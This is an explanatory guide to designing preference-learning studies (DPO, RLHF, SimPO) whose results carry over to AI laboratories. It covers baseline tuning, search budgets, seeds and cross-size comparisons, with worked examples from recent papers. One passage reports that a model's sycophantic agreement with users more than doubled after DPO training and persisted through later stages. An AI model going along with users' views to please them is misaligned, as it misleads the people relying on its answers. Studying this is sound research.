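# How to design academic preference-learning studies whose results hold up in AI laboratories

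## What preference learning is and why academic results may not carry over

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments that one answer to a request is better than another. It is part of post-training, the stages that turn a model pretrained on large amounts of text into a usable assistant. The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as not (rejected). For example, someone asks for a short poem about a goldfish, gets two poems and picks one. No program can check that choice, and nobody knows how to write a formula for it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. He adds that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so both answers in a pair may be wrong.

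University groups publish many methods for learning from preference pairs, but mostly test them on small models and public data. Laboratories that build AI assistants use larger models, their own data and more training stages, so a method that outperforms others in a university study may help them little.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The older way of using preference pairs then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. It relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

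$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of answers that the reward model no longer scores accurately. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

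Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route to the same goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. For a reward $r$, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The language model can then serve as its own reward model, and the loss for one preference pair becomes:

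$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("loser"). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The logarithms are natural, and training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

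Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two models give a pair these (invented) log-probabilities, which are large negative numbers because any particular long answer is very improbable:

| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −38 | −3 |

The bracket in the loss is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by $\beta$ = 0.1 gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models were identical and the bracket was zero, so the model has made some progress on this pair. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same shift would only bring the loss down to 0.67, and moving further from the reference could reduce it much more. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to where it began.

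The loss depends only on the difference between the two rows. If the model in training gave both answers −42, the differences would be −2 and −7. The bracket would again be 5 and the loss would not change, even though the chosen answer had become less probable than before. Chosen answers do become less probable in practice. To counter this, Meta added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

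Training can work without preferences when a program can check the answers, as with many problems in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes answers that pass the check more probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats RLVR as the newest type of post-training, separate from preference learning, which deals more with style and qualities that are hard to quantify.

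The usual order of these stages has changed quickly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard sequence of 2022 and 2023. By 2024 open laboratories, which publish their weights and a detailed account of their training, had settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) still follows that order. Closed laboratories, which publish neither, used many rounds of RLHF. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became central, and by June 2026 some recipes involved training many specialist models and then using them as teachers for a single final model. A new preference method therefore has to improve a sequence in which preference learning is one of several stages, and often not the main one.

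### Three grades of transfer, and adoption

A result transfers when it holds with a laboratory's own models, data and training recipe, but it can hold in weaker or stronger senses. In the weakest sense, the method still improves the laboratory's model. In a stronger sense, it still outperforms the alternatives. In the strongest sense, the improvement is about the same size, so a five-point gain in the academic paper is roughly five points in the laboratory.

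Even within one study, a method can keep helping as models grow while the size of its gain and its rank against other methods change. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of four sizes from the Qwen 2.5 family and scored them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO improved on the starting model at every size, by 14.4 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 17.9 at 1.5 billion, 3.8 at 3 billion and 8.0 at 7 billion. SFT on correct solutions beat DPO by about 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by about 7 at 7 billion. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because this is a single-author preprint with few repeated runs at the larger sizes, and the 3-billion models lost many points only for putting their answers in the wrong format.

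Whether a laboratory uses a method is a separate matter from all three grades. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and states, without figures, that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better than the reinforcement learning Meta had also tried. That is a claim about beating a rival method at scale. But a member of the team, quoted in Interconnects (Lambert's newsletter) in 2024, gave the simple training loop as a further reason, because it let people work on coding, mathematics and other areas in parallel and feed their data into the same process. Lambert thought at the time that reinforcement learning could eventually produce better results. A laboratory might well adopt a method that no longer has any performance advantage because it is convenient, or pass over one that would help because it is hard to fit into existing work.

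### How an academic study differs from production

**Model size and tuning.** Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Many academic experiments still use small models. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses one model with 3 billion parameters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) uses four models with 2.7 to 4 billion and tunes them with LoRA, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper states that transfer to larger models and to full fine-tuning remains to be verified.

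The best training settings also depend on model size. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found this for DPO's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess), while DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points. A new method can therefore appear to beat DPO only because the DPO runs had poor settings. In that case, a laboratory that tunes DPO for its own model would see no gain from switching.

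**Source of the answers.** On-policy data are comparisons between answers written by the model being trained or by a recent checkpoint of it (a saved intermediate version). Off-policy data compare answers from other models. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" more strictly means answers from the model's latest state, but Lambert notes that work on preference data uses the term more loosely, which is the usage here. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO, the first step is to sample both answers from the reference model. For their dialogue experiment, however, they trained Pythia-2.8B on a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations whose answers came from a different, unidentified model.

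Meta collected new comparisons after every round of training, each between answers from two different current models to the same prompt, and used mostly the latest batches for DPO. Old comparisons may lose value. Lambert recalls that his former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse preference data collected for one model on another, under a small paid contract, and failed. This is only an anecdote, and the cause of the failure is unclear. Not all academic studies rely on off-policy data. In *TPMM-DPO*, the current model writes new answers over three rounds.

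**Source of the labels.** Laboratories buy human preference data from specialised vendors, which is slow and expensive. In Lambert's account, the data arrive in weekly batches, and a small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The team uses the early batches to calibrate the instructions and expects to discard much of them. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model, though this does not always happen, and a team without a working training pipeline may not be able to use its data before they go stale. In 2024 Lambert guessed, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1.

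Very little of this material becomes public. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Lambert adds in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that contracts often restrict the release of such data, and that laboratories normally don't release their instructions to labellers. Companies also regard human data as a competitive advantage, so they have little reason to push for contracts that would let them release it.

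Most academic groups therefore use a model to label their data. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a frontier model's judgment costs less than a cent. Labelling the 12,000 training examples in *TPMM-DPO* would therefore cost from about $12,000 to more than $120,000 with people, and under $120 with a model. Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased. If he is right, a method that mainly helps by coping with random mistakes could look useless on model labels and still help on human ones. A method that exploits the labelling model's biases could look useful on model labels and not help on human ones. The risk is greater when the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the results, as in *TPMM-DPO*.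 If the labels come from an open judge, a language model with downloadable weights that decides which of two answers is better, other groups can at least repeat the labelling and look for biases.

**Prompts.** In the original DPO experiments, models continued film reviews, summarised Reddit posts and answered single questions. Meta's annotators held conversations with the models that averaged 3.8 turns, and the prompts became more complex as the models improved. About 82% of the comparisons were general English and 7% coding. These prompts still came from paid annotators. A company with a deployed assistant also has real-traffic prompts, which people type for their own purposes, and some companies show users two answers and record which one they pick. Some products use those choices for training and others only for evaluation.

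A typical academic study runs SFT, applies the preference method and measures the result, but training in AI laboratories can involve many more steps. Meta went through six rounds of SFT and DPO, and at each stage averaged the weights of models trained on different data or with different settings. OpenAI describes its updates to ChatGPT as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources, and its staff often test many minor adjustments separately before combining them. In a full recipe, meaning all the post-training stages that produce a released model, another stage may already provide what the new method adds. Unwanted effects can also outlast the stage that caused them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with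 the user's view) more than doubled after DPO, and that the effect persisted through RLVR.

An academic comparison may rest on one or two scores, and the choice of score can determine which method wins. When Li compared five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, whose training problems had supplied the data, but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best rate for tests with fixed answers. A laboratory has to care about both kinds of test. Meta adjusted its data mix in every round to maintain performance across a wide range of benchmarks, so a method that improved one score but lowered several others would have been hard to use.

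Researchers can narrow each of these gaps through the design of the study, though they can rarely close one completely:

| Difference | Common in academic studies | Common in laboratories | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | One or a few models of a few billion parameters | Models up to hundreds of billions of parameters | Repeat the comparison across several model sizes and datasets |
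| Tuning | Settings borrowed from earlier work | Settings chosen for the laboratory's own model | Give the baseline the same tuning as the new method |
| Source of answers | Public, often off-policy pairs | Fresh answers from current models | Collect comparisons from the model being trained |
| Source of labels | A language model or reward model | Paid annotators as well as models | Use an open judge and check it against people |
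| Prompts | Public datasets, often single questions | Long conversations and real traffic | Test on real-traffic prompts |
| Surrounding stages | SFT and one preference stage | Several rounds, often with RLVR or other reinforcement learning | Test the method inside a full recipe |
| Evaluation | One or two headline scores | Many benchmarks and internal tests | Report several kinds of evaluation; work jointly with a laboratory to reach its own tests |

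## Giving the baseline the same tuning as the new method

Poor settings for DPO can make a new method look better than it is. This can happen when a team tries many settings for its own method during development, then runs the DPO baseline once with values copied from an earlier paper. DPO's most important settings are the learning rate and β.

### How a false gain arises

Suppose a new method and the baseline are equally good. For either one, the benchmark scores of settings picked at random from the plausible range follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. The team tries 20 settings for the new method, keeps the best, and runs the baseline at one setting. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method scores about 55.6 on average and the baseline 50.

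If the new method performs no differently from the baseline but is run with 20 settings to the baseline's one, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. The new method therefore wins with probability 20/21, or about 95%. With 20 settings each, the probability falls to 50%.

Some of the 5.6 points are luck. Say that real differences between settings have a standard deviation of 2.4 and random variation between runs has one of 1.8 (the squares add up to 3²). Real differences then account for 64% of the variance, and for the same share of the apparent gain:

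| What the team does | New method | Baseline | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the best of 20 settings against one baseline setting | 55.6 | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| Retrains the winning setting with a new random seed | 53.6 | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| Also searches 20 settings for the baseline and retrains its winner | 53.6 | 53.6 | 0 |

Rerunning the tuned method with a new seed removes the part of its advantage that came from luck, but removing the part that came from better settings requires tuning the baseline too. Real baseline settings are not drawn at random, so a published default may be better than a typical setting, or it may be worse because it suits a different model.

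Published search budgets differ between methods. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of two settings for a variant called R-DPO. Under the assumptions above, R-DPO would beat an equally good DPO 80% of the time (12/15). The paper lists only two values for its own method, so the imbalance here favours one baseline over another. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) suggests that earlier work on preference methods may have underestimated the importance of tuning and therefore reported weak baselines.

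The clearest measurements of false gains come from other kinds of training. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on variants of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. On mathematics problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 percentage points of each other, but the methods needed very different learning rates. Their results for a 1-billion-parameter model show how a single learning rate can mislead:

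| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA (a variant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

A study at the lower rate would report that PiSSA gains 4.6 points, while a study at the higher rate would report that it loses 4.3. These experiments used SFT. Other studies have reported higher peaks, even after thorough sweeps, for some variants that Lee and colleagues did not test. In preference learning, Li compared 20 variants of DPO, including plain DPO, and found that none of the other 19 was significantly better than plain DPO.

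Tuning the baseline can shrink a gain without eliminating it. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared two forms of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly during training. With shared settings, the newer form was better by 0.035 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). With separate tuning, the gap fell by more than 90%, to 0.0026, but it appeared with all four seeds tested. Over an eightfold increase in model size, the untuned gap shrank while the tuned gap grew, which suggests that the tuned gap better predicts what a laboratory would see. But the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and the larger sizes were tested with one seed each.

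### How much the settings matter for DPO

Mahadik and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on DPO itself. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with one pass of DPO over about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset. At each size, they tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β. Nine were common to all sizes: learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶, each with β at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

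Every model then took eleven benchmarks. Seven have automatic scoring and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. The other four measure the quality of chat answers, with a language model as judge. The team ran the chat benchmarks with two judges separately, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B. One of these four benchmarks gives an Elo rating, in which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to this probability of winning a comparison:

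$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one Bradley-Terry point. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings scored 295 Elo points above the worst, so they would win 84.5% of comparisons against them. DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT model means it would beat that model 73% of the time. The worst settings left the model below the SFT model, so bad tuning can more than cancel the benefit of DPO. A new method that beat DPO by 50 Elo points would win 57% of comparisons, but that lead is only about a sixth of the gap between DPO's best and worst settings.

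### Equal budgets and a joint search

In a fair search, both methods get the same number of training runs of the same length, starting from the same SFT model and using the same data. Their settings can differ, since each method may need its own. The new method's budget should include the informal trials run while developing it, which are easy to forget. If the new method has an extra setting to tune, it should still get no more runs in the main comparison, because a laboratory would have to pay for those runs too.

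Learning rate and β need a joint search because β affects the speed of learning as well as the pull towards the reference model. If Δ stands for the bracket in the DPO loss, the slope of the loss is:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Training starts with Δ at zero, where the slope is −β/2, so cutting β to a tenth cuts the first gradients to a tenth. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* confirmed this for β values spanning a factor of 20. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate β. A sweep over β alone can therefore make a low β look bad when it only needed a higher learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the updates, hide much of the effect except at very small β.

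Five learning rates and four values of β make a grid of 20 runs. *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead searches in two stages. For DPO, it first tries seven values of β at one learning rate, then tries the two best values of β at four other learning rates. This takes 15 runs, while a full grid over the same values would take 35. However, the first stage may discard a β that would have been best at another learning rate.

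If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the search should go further in that direction. When Mahadik and colleagues used the Dolci data, a β of 0.01 gave the best average over all eleven benchmarks at every model size. This was the lowest value they tested, so the optimum may well be lower.

When a full search for every baseline takes too much compute, researchers can still test for poor tuning with a smaller one. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason, swept six learning rates for two of its baselines. Neither baseline exceeded about 35% accuracy, well below the new method. The sweep used one seed and left all other settings fixed, but it makes a badly chosen learning rate an unlikely explanation for the gain.

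### Which score to tune for

The cheapest score is the validation loss, meaning the DPO loss on preference pairs held out from training. It requires no new answers and no judge. To see how well it works, Mahadik and colleagues used normalised regret, which measures how far a chosen setting falls short of the best one tested:

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

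Regret runs from 0 for the best tested setting to 1 for the worst. If the best setting scores 60, the worst 50 and the chosen one 57, regret is 0.3. Regret doesn't measure the absolute size of the loss, which can be small even when regret is high if all settings perform about equally well.

Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the seven automatically scored benchmarks and 0.62 on the four chat benchmarks. A random pick would average 0.5 if scores were evenly spread, so the loss was about as useful as no information. At 0.6 billion parameters it picked the worst setting for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and good performance was 0.10 for the automatically scored benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 for all eleven. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one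 is the reverse of the other.)

The loss depends directly on β, as in the worked example in the previous section, but this explains only part of the problem. When Mahadik and colleagues compared only settings with the same β, the correlation between the loss and the eleven-benchmark average still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. Validation loss did better in an earlier set of searches that used a different form of SFT. Its average regret there was 0.16 on automatically scored benchmarks, but 0.39 on chat.

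Benchmarks are a better basis for tuning, but they have to match the intended use. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rates for chat and for automatically scored benchmarks differed by a factor of ten, an even wider gap than at 4 billion. The chat benchmarks ranked the settings fairly similarly, with average correlations between pairs of benchmarks from 0.47 to 0.84 across the five model sizes. The averages for the automatically scored benchmarks were only −0.10 to 0.27, which is partly to be expected because they test different abilities.

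For a chat model, Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing settings on several chat benchmarks and then checking the other benchmarks one by one for losses. The chat benchmarks use different scales, so they subtract each one's mean score across settings and divide by its standard deviation before averaging. Relying on a single chat benchmark would be risky because, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AlpacaEval's ranking of the settings was very different from the rankings on the other three, which were close to each other.

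The choice of judge made less difference, at least above the smallest size. On the combined chat score, the two judges' rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion. The smallest model's answers may have been too similar to tell apart. High agreement doesn't rule out biases that both judges share.

Whatever score is used for tuning, the final comparison should use prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. Otherwise some of the luck from the selection will carry over into the result.

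### Why old settings are a poor substitute

Mahadik and colleagues found that reusing settings that worked elsewhere, which would save a search, often fails. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine common settings agreed between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models (correlation 0.70) and among the three larger ones (0.48 to 0.82). Between the two groups, every correlation was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. With only nine settings, a correlation weaker than about 0.7 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the consistent pattern matters more than any single value.

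A setting that worked well for one model could work badly for another of similar size. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, the best common setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion one, with a regret of 0.997. By contrast, the best setting for the 0.6-billion model had a regret of only 0.29 on the much larger 8-billion model. Settings also didn't carry over reliably between model families. The rankings of the nine settings on the 4-billion Qwen3 and 3-billion Llama models were nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.67.

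The team then repeated the nine settings on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The middle columns below show the regret over all eleven benchmarks from using one dataset's best setting on the other. The last column shows how well the ranking after about 30% of training on Dolci matched the final one.

| Qwen3 size | Best Dolci setting used on UltraFeedback | Best UltraFeedback setting used on Dolci | Correlation of early and final rankings |
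|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine settings on UltraFeedback was the worst on Dolci, and vice versa. This comparison covers only two datasets, which differ in size as well as content. A run on UltraFeedback had about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, which may partly explain why the highest learning rate tested worked best on UltraFeedback at every model size.

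*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the AI laboratory Ai2, reported that the best learning rate for a 70-billion-parameter model was either 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the mix of preference data. A university group that uses a laboratory's settings on a different model or dataset may therefore still have a badly tuned baseline.

Short runs on the target model are a better shortcut. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 30% of training was also the best at the end. But early rankings can mislead. In one UltraFeedback series, their correlation with the final chat ranking fell to 0.08 at about 20% of training and recovered to 0.72 at about 30%. A safer approach is to use short runs to drop the clearly weak settings, then train several of the leaders to the end. In simulations based on the finished runs, search methods that learn from earlier results beat random search,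 but only when the budget allowed them more than their first few trials.

### Repeated seeds and a rule fixed in advance

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be noise. One seed is reasonable in a broad search, but a final comparison between two methods needs more. In the invented example above, scores varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a real gain of 2 points could easily be measured as 0 or 4. With five seeds per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1, which still leaves a 2-point gain uncertain.

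Real variation between seeds can be just as large. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. Li had earlier found no variation for most methods because the code never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, which made supposedly separate runs identical. Exactly equal scores across seeds are therefore a reason to check the code for a similar bug.

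Confidence intervals often leave out variation from training and configuration choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a 52.2% win rate for one DPO variant against DPO, with an interval from 45.8% to 58.7%. The paper states that its intervals treat the trained models as fixed and do not adjust for the choice of configuration. All its comparisons use a single seed, so the full uncertainty must be greater.

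Even with several seeds, a team can still get a favourable result by adding runs until the new method wins, or by choosing the benchmark afterwards. To prevent this, it should write down the following before the search starts:

- the range of settings and the number of runs for each method
- the score that decides which setting wins, and when to extend the grid
- the number of new seeds for the two winning settings, and the prompts for the final test
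- the smallest gain that would count as useful.

Xin's study followed such a plan. Xin first compared both methods at shared settings, then searched a grid for both and extended it where the best setting fell on the edge. At the smallest size, Xin then retrained each method at its best setting, using the same four seeds for both. Xin had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.002 bits per byte would not matter in practice. The tuned gain was slightly above that, but its 95% interval ran from 0.0018 to 0.0034, so Xin described it as consistent rather than large.

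## Repeating the comparison across model sizes and datasets

Comparing two methods on one model and one dataset shows only which is better in that setting, even if the team tunes both methods, runs several seeds and fixes its rules in advance. A laboratory has a larger model and different data, so the team also needs to know whether the gap between the methods changes with model size or with the data. Statisticians call such a change an interaction, and detecting one requires comparing the methods in more than one setting.

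For model size $s$, let $G(s)$ be the new method's score minus the baseline's. The interaction between method and size is $G(s_2) - G(s_1)$, which is zero if the gap stays the same. Here are four invented methods, each 3 points better than its baseline on average:

| Pattern | Gap at 1B | Gap at 3B | Gap at 9B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
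| Growing | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Crossing | −2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The average across model sizes hides how each method's benefit changes with size, which a laboratory would want to know. The shrinking method looks best at 1 billion parameters but may be useless at 30 billion. A team that tested only at 1 billion would reject the crossing method, which helps most at 9 billion.

Some interactions come only from the scale of the score. A method that removes a fifth of all errors gains 10 points when the baseline scores 50%, but only 2 points when the baseline scores 90%. This ceiling effect can shrink the gap between two methods but can't reverse their order.

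Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps, because they combine the noise of four scores instead of two. In the earlier invented example, five seeds per method gave the gap a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The interaction between two sizes would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. To measure the interaction as precisely as the gap, a team needs twice as many runs at each size.

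### Choosing sizes, families and datasets

Three sizes from one model family are a sensible minimum. Two sizes can show that the gap has changed, and a third shows whether the change continues. Each size should be larger than the last by a similar factor, as with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, an architecture and much of their training data, so size is the main difference between them.

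Testing a second model family at one or more sizes guards against results that depend on a peculiarity of the first. Mahadik and colleagues, for example, found nearly opposite rankings of DPO settings for Qwen3 and Llama.

The datasets should differ in who wrote the answers, who labelled them, and which tasks they cover. Two popular public datasets may be less independent than they seem, since some contain data copied from others. Cutting the datasets to the same number of pairs also helps, because otherwise a difference in results could come from quantity as well as content.

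With two methods, three model sizes, two datasets and three seeds, this design requires 36 final runs. Adding one size from a second model family requires 12 more. Each combination of method, model and dataset also needs its own tuning, because settings that work well for one often don't work well for another. If this is too much, the team can drop some combinations, but it shouldn't test a small model on one dataset and a large model on another, because it couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model size or the data.

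The results should include:

- the gap for every combination, with an interval
- the number of combinations in which the new method wins, and its worst result
- the rank correlation between sizes and between datasets, if there are more than two methods
- the average, after all of these.

### A ranking that changed with size

Li's March 2026 study directly tests whether rankings hold across model sizes. According to Li, the much larger *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but all at one model size. That many runs can settle the ranking at that size, but they can't show whether it changes at another.

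Li implemented 51 algorithms in a single codebase and made about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. The main comparison covers eight algorithms at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Another 100 runs cover DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. The remaining runs vary individual settings. The project took about 235 hours on H100 GPUs, which Li prices at roughly $705.

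All the training problems came from GSM8K. The preference pairs came from models' own attempts at these problems, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The starting models were the "Instruct" versions of Qwen 2.5, which had already been post-trained.

Three of the eight algorithms use reinforcement learning and needed two GPUs per run, so Li tested them only up to 1.5 billion parameters. The best of them led every other method there with 58.0%. The other five have scores at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. Besides SFT and DPO, they are IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance from a fixed target; KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad; and SimPO. SimPO has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$:

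$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead. These are Li's GSM8K scores in percent, with ranks in brackets:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 (2.5) | 54.4 (1) | 76.4 (5) | 54.9 |
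| DPO | 34.0 (2.5) | 49.1 (4) | 83.9 (2) | 55.6 |
| IPO | 34.5 (1) | 52.2 (2) | 81.4 (3) | 56.0 |
| KTO | 33.8 (4) | 51.2 (3) | 80.2 (4) | 55.1 |
| SimPO | 26.1 (5) | 38.7 (5) | 85.8 (1) | 50.2 |

SimPO goes from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, and SFT goes the other way. To put a number on the change, take the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks. From 1.5 to 7 billion, the differences are 4 for SFT, 2 for DPO, 1 for IPO, 1 for KTO and 4 for SimPO, ignoring signs. For $n$ methods without ties, the rank correlation is:

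$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times(16+4+1+1+16)}{5\times 24} = -0.9$$

IPO stays ahead of KTO at both sizes, so the reversal is not complete, as it would be with a rank correlation of −1, although Li describes it that way. Five of the 120 possible orders come at least this close to a full reversal, so two unrelated rankings would do so about 4% of the time. Adjusted for the tie, the rank correlation is 0.67 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and −0.36 between 0.5 and 7 billion.

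The averages would have been a poor guide to which method leads at a given model size. IPO has the highest average but leads only at 0.5 billion parameters, and SimPO has by far the lowest average but leads at 7 billion.

Rank correlations give a tiny lead as much weight as a large one. At 0.5 billion parameters, the top four methods are within 0.7 points of each other, a gap of nine problems out of 1,319. Treating those four as tied changes the correlation with the 7-billion-parameter ranking from −0.36 to −0.71. A team that has run each method with several seeds can deal with this by recalculating the correlation for many random selections of runs and reporting the range.

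### How far the reversal depends on the design

Li's main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Flexible scoring also accepts a number found elsewhere in the text. The choice makes a large difference at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model gets 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. DPO appears to improve that model under strict scoring but lowers its accuracy by 20 points under flexible scoring.

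At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring puts SimPO fourth of the five methods, with 81.0% against 85.0% for DPO. But flexible scoring may be unfair to SimPO. A model could give the right answer in the right format and then write further numbers, one of which the flexible rule picks up. A rough compromise is to give each method the higher of its two scores. The table shows SimPO's score minus DPO's under each rule, using Li's original runs throughout:

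| Scoring | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −7.7 | −9.6 | +2.0 |
| Flexible | −6.8 | −2.4 | −4.0 |
| Higher of the two | −7.7 | −2.4 | +0.8 |

SimPO is far behind DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and closer at 7 billion under every scoring rule, but whether it overtakes DPO depends on the rule. SFT's fall from first to last place is more robust because it appears under both strict and flexible scoring.

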